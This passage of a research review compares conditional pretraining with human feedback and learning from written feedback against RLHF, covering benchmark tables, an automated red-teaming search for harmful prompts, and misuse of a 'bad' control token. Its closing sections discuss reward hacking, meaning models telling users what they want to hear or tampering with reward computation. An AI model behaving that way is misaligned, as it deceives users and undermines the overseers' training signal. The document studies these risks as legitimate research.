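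Code was the exception, as conditional training did worse than MLE on HumanEval and no better than filtering, AWR or RWR. Filtering was the only one of the five PHF objectives to match MLE, and only when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. The abstract's claim that conditional training maintains performance on downstream tasks therefore holds for prose but not for programming. The result also casts doubt on KL divergence as a measure of capability, since filtering had the best HumanEval results of the PHF objectives despite having the largest divergence from Codex.

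Conditional training made the models' outputs somewhat less varied, which might be expected from a method that imitates a small part of the internet. The outputs did not become noticeably more repetitive, and none of the objectives caused anything like the distribution collapse that maximising a reward can cause.

### Red-teaming

Samples drawn without a prompt reveal little about what a model does when someone is trying to make it misbehave, so Korbak and colleagues automated the search for harmful prompts, known as red-teaming. They started with a pool of prompts written by people and scored each by how badly the model under test responded, on average, across 512 responses. They picked four prompts, favouring the most harmful, and showed them to InstructGPT as examples for writing 20 more. They added the new prompts to the pool and ran this cycle for ten rounds. They repeated the whole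 search ten times for each model and task.

On toxicity and personal information, conditional training's average score after ten rounds was up to ten times lower than MLE's. Conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust objectives, but unlikelihood training did best by a wide margin on toxicity, though it was the least robust on personal information. Its success on toxicity held up on a fixed set of difficult prompts from another benchmark, so the search alone doesn't explain it. But the unlikelihood model for toxicity had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, and some of its robustness may reflect how poorly it continued any text.

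Every model's average score was still rising after the tenth round. Korbak and colleagues concluded that PHF makes models more robust than MLE does, but leaves weaknesses that an attacker can find using only the model's responses.

The results are less favourable for the most harmful individual prompts than on average. On toxicity, the worst prompt listed for the MLE model produced responses with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood. On the other two tasks, the conditionally trained model had a worse score on its worst prompt than the MLE model had on its own. A list of made-up email addresses led the conditionally trained model to produce one item of personal information about every 17 characters (a score of 0.058), while the worst prompt for the MLE model scored 0.036. On Python style, the scores were 0.71 for conditional training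 and 0.41 for MLE, although these include violations in the prompts themselves. Single prompts from separate searches are weak evidence, but they suggest that a "good" token at the start can fail to prevent a bad continuation when the prompt strongly implies one.

Later work tries to prevent this. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, point out that whoever writes the context can shift any property a model has to infer from it. They extend the two control tokens to hundreds of features and feed them to the model through a separate channel, which the text can't alter.

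### The "bad" mode

When Korbak and colleagues posted their results on an online forum, several readers asked what happens if someone supplies the "bad" token instead. Training a model this way also gives its users a way to elicit the behaviour the developer wanted to avoid. One of the researchers replied that they had tried it and that the models did tend to write toxic text, though not all the time, since "bad" covered about 95% of sentences. They had not systematically compared the models' capabilities under the two tokens.

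Two suggestions in the discussion were to delete the "bad" token from the vocabulary and the model's parameters just before release, and to block the corresponding direction in the model's activations. Neither would remove what the model learned from the text, and the red-teaming prompts produced bad outputs without using the token. Deleting the token would still make misuse less convenient. This matters most for models whose weights are public, because a company that serves a model over the internet can refuse to pass the token on.

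*Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses a narrower tag than the "bad" tag in the earlier experiments, which covered nearly everything. The new tag is inserted at random positions in unsafe passages and never in safe ones. When the model generates text, the system steers away from continuations that are likely to lead to the tag.

### What scoring the corpus costs

Another reader objected that PHF is much harder than finetuning an existing model, since it requires tagging a whole corpus and training from scratch. The reply was that a small, efficient scorer would need only a fraction of the computation used for pretraining, and that developers can reuse the scores in every later run on the same text. PHF also needs no more human labels than RLHF if both use the same reward model, though it has to run that model many more times.

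The computation that scoring adds depends mostly on the relative sizes of the scorer and the model. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximation that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and scoring takes two. Detoxify is about as large as the models in these experiments, so scoring the toxicity data would have added about a third to the computation needed to train one model. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the same scorer would add about 0.3%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which scored a pretraining corpus to filter it, likewise put the added computation at less than 1% of training.

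A judgment that needs a larger scorer, such as whether a claim is true, would take more compute. The reply also doesn't answer the other half of the objection, which is that developers who change their minds about which preferences matter have to score the text again and repeat the pretraining. Castillo and colleagues identify this as a major problem with conditional pretraining in general.

### Larger models

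GPT-3 is about 1,400 times the size of the models in these experiments. When a reader asked whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters, the researchers said they weren't sure. They thought the steady improvement with more data might be weak evidence that pretraining with human feedback (PHF) would also improve with model size.

Their paper also mentions a larger system, Google's PaLM 2, whose developers reported good results on toxicity after adding control tokens to only part of the pretraining data. But *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus, notes that Google gave too little detail about the method for others to assess it. Cui and colleagues have since trained models of 7.5 to 12 billion parameters on text with quality labels, which improved the models' results in mathematics and code. This shows that labels can work at a larger scale, but Cui and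 colleagues used them to mark how useful the text was for learning, not whether people would object to it.

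## Whether the two methods can replace RLHF

Neither project reported a direct comparison with a full RLHF run. Scheurer and colleagues compared ILF with best-of-64 sampling instead, because best-of-N often does about as well as RLHF and is simpler to run. Korbak and colleagues tried finetuning with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, but left those runs out of their paper because the results weren't competitive with supervised finetuning. In their post about the work, they also say they used supervised finetuning because it made the comparison more like-for-like. Both reasons may be true, but weak reinforcement-learning results on a 124-million-parameter model are poor evidence of what well-tuned RLHF can do on a large one.

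### ILF against best-of-64 sampling

For the comparison with ILF, the annotators who wrote the feedback also chose between two summaries of each of the 5,000 posts. Scheurer and colleagues used these choices to train a reward model with 13 billion parameters. It predicted people's choices on new pairs 73% of the time, about as often as annotators agreed with one another. InstructGPT then wrote 64 summaries of each test post, and the reward model picked one.

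The full results come from the second of the two human evaluations, in which ILF scored 36.0% rather than 31.3%. Standard errors are just under two percentage points.

| Method | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| Best-of-64, summaries by the ILF model | 50.8% |
| Best-of-64, summaries by InstructGPT | 45.1% |
| ILF alone | 36.0% |
| Finetuning on human summaries | 35.4% |
| Finetuning on feedback and refinements together | 26.1% |

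Best-of-64 beat a single round of ILF by nine points, about three and a half standard errors of the difference. Its human input was also quicker to collect. Annotators averaged 62 seconds per comparison and 183 per piece of feedback, so 5,000 comparisons would take about 85 hours and 5,000 pieces of feedback about 250. After training, ILF needs less computation, because its model writes one summary per request while best-of-64 writes and scores 64. RLHF would largely cancel that advantage, since it trains the model to produce high-scoring text on the first attempt.

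The hybrid in the top row matched the annotators' own summaries. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that written feedback and comparisons teach a model different things about what people want. Using the ILF model in place of InstructGPT added 5.7 points to best-of-64, about two standard errors. But nobody ran best-of-64 on a GPT-3 model finetuned on other summaries, so some of the gain may come from finetuning in general. The result is a reason to use ILF together with a reward model rather than in place of one.

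The ILF researchers say the method is not a drop-in replacement for RLHF, mainly because it needs new human writing for every output it improves, while developers can reuse a reward model. Chen and colleagues note that moving ILF to another model or task requires new feedback, although they think gains on one dataset might carry over to similar ones. The researchers hoped further rounds would close the gap with best-of-64, but their small trial of this gave mixed results.

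### Letting a model write the criticism

If a language model could write good feedback, most of this cost would disappear. The last row of the table shows one attempt, in which Scheurer and colleagues trained GPT-3 to read an InstructGPT summary, write feedback on it and then write the refinement. This did much worse than ordinary ILF, and they suspect that producing both texts was too hard for the model or needed more data and tuning.

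Chen and colleagues replaced human feedback on code with feedback from InstructGPT, which also repaired the faulty programs. They then finetuned CodeGen on the repairs. CodeGen solved 19% of the test exercises at the first attempt when InstructGPT had seen one worked example and 25% when it had seen two. Neither result improved on the 26% that CodeGen solved without finetuning, whereas human feedback raised the figure to 36%. Collecting InstructGPT's feedback on up to 200 exercises helped a little but did not close the gap with human feedback.

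InstructGPT's comments were often useless. In a sample of 50, 14% identified no errors, although every program had failed its tests, and 8% were unrelated to the program. The human comments had neither problem. InstructGPT's repairs were often correct even when its comments were wrong, which suggests that it was partly solving the exercises from scratch.

This experiment changed the source of both the feedback and the repairs, so it can't show how much of the drop in performance came from the feedback. In the journal version, the finetuned model reached 34% when GPT-3.5 wrote repairs from human feedback, which suggests that the model-written feedback was the weaker part. Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and model feedback to narrow as models improved.

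Anthropic had already used model-written criticism in Constitutional AI, a training method published in 2022 with Perez among the co-authors. A model criticises its own answer in light of a written principle, revises the answer, and then learns to give the revised version directly. Scheurer and colleagues describe this as ILF with a language model supplying the feedback. People write the principles once instead of commenting on every output. In Constitutional AI, however, this version of ILF's central step is only a first stage that prepares the model for reinforcement learning. In the second stage, a language model compares pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

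### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

Song and colleagues went further in February 2026 by adding written critiques to reinforcement learning. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using critiques written by a Qwen model with 235 billion. The Llama model attempts a problem, reads a critique and tries again. At test time it gets one attempt and no critique, so it has to learn from the critiques during training, as in ILF.

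They propose two ways to do this. The first, self-distillation, trains the model to give its revised answer straight away, with a weight that depends on how much better the revision is than the model's usual first attempt. With $r_1$ for the revision's score and $\bar{r}_0$ for the average score of the model's first attempts at the same problem, the weight is

$$w = r_1 - \bar{r}_0.$$

Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct and a correct answer scores 1. A correct revision then gets a weight of 0.75 and an incorrect one gets −0.25, so training makes the incorrect revision less likely. If all the first attempts were correct, a correct revision would get a weight of zero because it would not improve on them.

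ILF's finetuning step is a special case in which the weight is just $r_1$, so correct revisions count fully and incorrect ones are ignored. Song and colleagues found that this version did worse than self-distillation on logic puzzles and mathematics. They tested it as an extra term alongside reinforcement learning, with critiques from a model, so the experiment is a fair test of ILF's update rule but not of the whole method, which relies on human feedback and a choice among several refinements.

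The second proposal, feedback modelling, uses ordinary reinforcement learning but also trains the model to predict the critique. A wrong answer earns no reward, but its critique still gives the model many words to learn from.

The table gives scores for a single attempt without feedback. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about people who each either always lie or always tell the truth, and MATH500 is a set of competition problems. Scores on both are the fraction of correct answers, while WritingBench scores range from 1 to 10.

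| Training | Knights and Knaves | MATH500 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.058 | 0.376 | 5.71 |
| Reward only | 0.373 | 0.526 | 5.92 |
| Reward, with critiques between attempts | 0.352 | 0.523 | 6.29 |
| Self-distillation | 0.802 | 0.548 | 6.71 |
| Feedback modelling | 0.880 | 0.567 | 6.39 |

On the puzzle, both methods more than doubled the score of reward-only training. The gains in mathematics were only two to four points. Critiques help little on either task if the model only reads them between attempts and is not trained to improve its first attempt (third row).

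To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced them with a sentence stating only whether the model's answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on both the puzzle and mathematics. This is stronger evidence for written feedback than the ILF summarisation results, where asking for a revision without any feedback produced much of the improvement. Some of the benefit may still be knowledge from a critic about 30 times the learner's size, and a developer training the most capable model available would have no such critic.

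### Feedback from the start or only at the end

The evidence for PHF over the usual order of training comes from an experiment on timing. Korbak and colleagues pretrained models in the standard way on 50% or 90% of the text, then switched them to the feedback objectives for the rest. They tuned the training settings separately for each switch and compared the results with conditional training from the start. Even the shorter feedback period, at 10% of the pretraining text, was long compared with the finetuning studies they cite, which used between 0.1% and 1.6% as much text as pretraining.

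Conditional training from the start had the lowest misalignment score on all three tasks, by a large margin on toxicity and personal information. It was also more robust to red-teaming. On personal information, attackers needed ten rounds to raise its score to the level a finetuned model reached after one.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" overstates how much better feedback throughout pretraining works on personal information than feedback for only the last 300 million tokens. It calls the former "two to three times more effective", but its scores are 0.0013 for conditional training throughout, 0.0018 for a switch to it halfway and 0.0023 for a switch at 90%. The late switch therefore left the score about 1.8 times as high as conditional training throughout, and the halfway switch about 1.4 times. The same passage attributes the 0.0023 to finetuning on 3.3 billion tokens,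 which must be a slip, since that was the budget for the entire training run.

Korbak and colleagues explain the gap with their Fresh Start Hypothesis, that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. But the model that got feedback throughout training also trained on ten times as much scored text as the one that got it only for the last 10%. It may have done better because it had less to unlearn, or simply because it trained on more feedback. Korbak and colleagues themselves conclude that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to keep the amount of scored text fixed and vary when the model trains on it.

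### Later work on timing

*Safety Pretraining* tested the idea on models with 1.7 billion parameters. After safety finetuning, nearly all of them refused harmful requests, whatever their pretraining. When the models were then finetuned on school mathematics, those that had seen harmfulness tags in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for those that had seen the tags only in finetuning.

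Besides getting tags earlier, the 8% model appears to have had other changes to its pretraining data, including rewritten versions of harmful pages, examples of refusals, and texts explaining why certain behaviour is wrong. Without tags, those changes lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. Adding tags in pretraining therefore accounts for a further drop of about 12 points, compared with about 9 from adding them when finetuning an ordinary model. The comparison still favours early tags, especially relative to each model's starting rate, but by much less than the gap between 8% and 30%.

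Another result supports Korbak and colleagues' decision to label bad text instead of deleting it. When the researchers trained only on the safest documents, the compliance rate rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. They suggest that a model never exposed to harmful material does not learn how to respond to it.

Work by Tice and colleagues in 2026 complicates the case for starting early. They added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. The effect lasted through the later stages of training, which is consistent with the Fresh Start Hypothesis. But most of it came from the last 10% of pretraining, whereas Korbak and colleagues found that feedback confined to the last 10% was clearly worse than feedback throughout. Tice and colleagues added examples of good conduct, while Korbak and colleagues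 taught models to distinguish bad text from the rest, so how early developers need to act may depend on what they want a model to learn.

RLHF would still have a role even if there were strong evidence for using human feedback during pretraining (PHF). Korbak and colleagues expected PHF to be less sample-efficient than RLHF at producing an assistant such as ChatGPT. They proposed, more modestly, that conditional training could reduce how much RLHF a model needs afterwards.

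### Predictive models and reward maximisers

Both groups also argued that their methods might be safer than RLHF even if they performed no better. ILF and conditional training are supervised, so they produce a model that predicts text of a certain kind, whereas reinforcement learning produces a model that acts to obtain reward. A capable model of the second kind might get reward in ways nobody intended, such as telling users what they want to hear or, in an extreme case, tampering with the system that computes the reward.

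*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a model trained to predict is more likely to end up pursuing that objective because it is so simple, and that careful conditioning of predictive models is the safest known way to get abilities at or slightly above human level. Korbak and colleagues add that a conditionally trained model stays close to human writing if its prompts also resemble that writing, and that catastrophic actions are very unlikely continuations of such text. Its objective covers only the next piece of text, which may make long-term goals less likely to form.

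The contrast is less sharp than it first appears because, on the Bayesian reading, RLHF with a KL penalty also aims at a conditioned version of the pretrained model. Korbak and colleagues accept this but reply that it is far less clear what RLHF has conditioned the model on. A developer can at least state a condition such as "good according to this classifier".

The argument is weaker for ILF. It trains on the refinements that score highest under a selection rule, so repeated rounds of generating, selecting and imitating would push the model towards whatever scores well under that rule. The hybrid with the 50.8% win rate relies even more on a reward, since it picks the best of 64 outputs each time. Chen and colleagues see an advantage in feedback on how a model should change its work, not only on whether the result was good. In their experiments, however, they used unit tests to choose which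 repairs to keep, and these tests check only the result.

Both groups concede that prediction has its own risk, because a model that predicts text well can also predict what a malicious agent would write. As AI systems write more of the internet, a model may increasingly treat a document as the work of an AI, possibly a badly aligned one, and continue it as that AI would. ILF is particularly exposed to this risk because a model writes all of its refinements. The researchers suggest asking for refinements that look as human as possible and selecting the ones that do, but they acknowledge that a model would still be writing them. None of their experiments tested whether either method avoids the failures they attribute to reinforcement learning.

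### Outputs that people cannot judge

Neither method solves RLHF's problem of how to supervise work that people cannot evaluate. An annotator who can't find the flaw in a long proof can't write useful criticism of it. In PHF, the problem arises earlier, in the scorers. They learn from people's judgments or follow rules that people wrote, so they will repeat those people's mistakes across the whole training corpus.

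Chen and colleagues call ILF a weak form of scalable oversight (methods for supervising models on tasks that people struggle to judge) because a person can improve the model by evaluating its output, without having to produce a better one. This helps when criticising an output is easier than producing one, as is often the case with code. But written criticism can also be harder to give than a comparison, since people can sometimes tell which of two answers is better without being able to explain why.

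The proposed remedies would work equally well for RLHF. The ILF researchers suggest AI assistants that help people write feedback, and selection models that predict what people would prefer if they had such help. Korbak and colleagues suggest scoring pretraining text with reward models built from better human judgments, for example from debates in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The ILF researchers warn that without progress on this problem, their method may not reliably align models.
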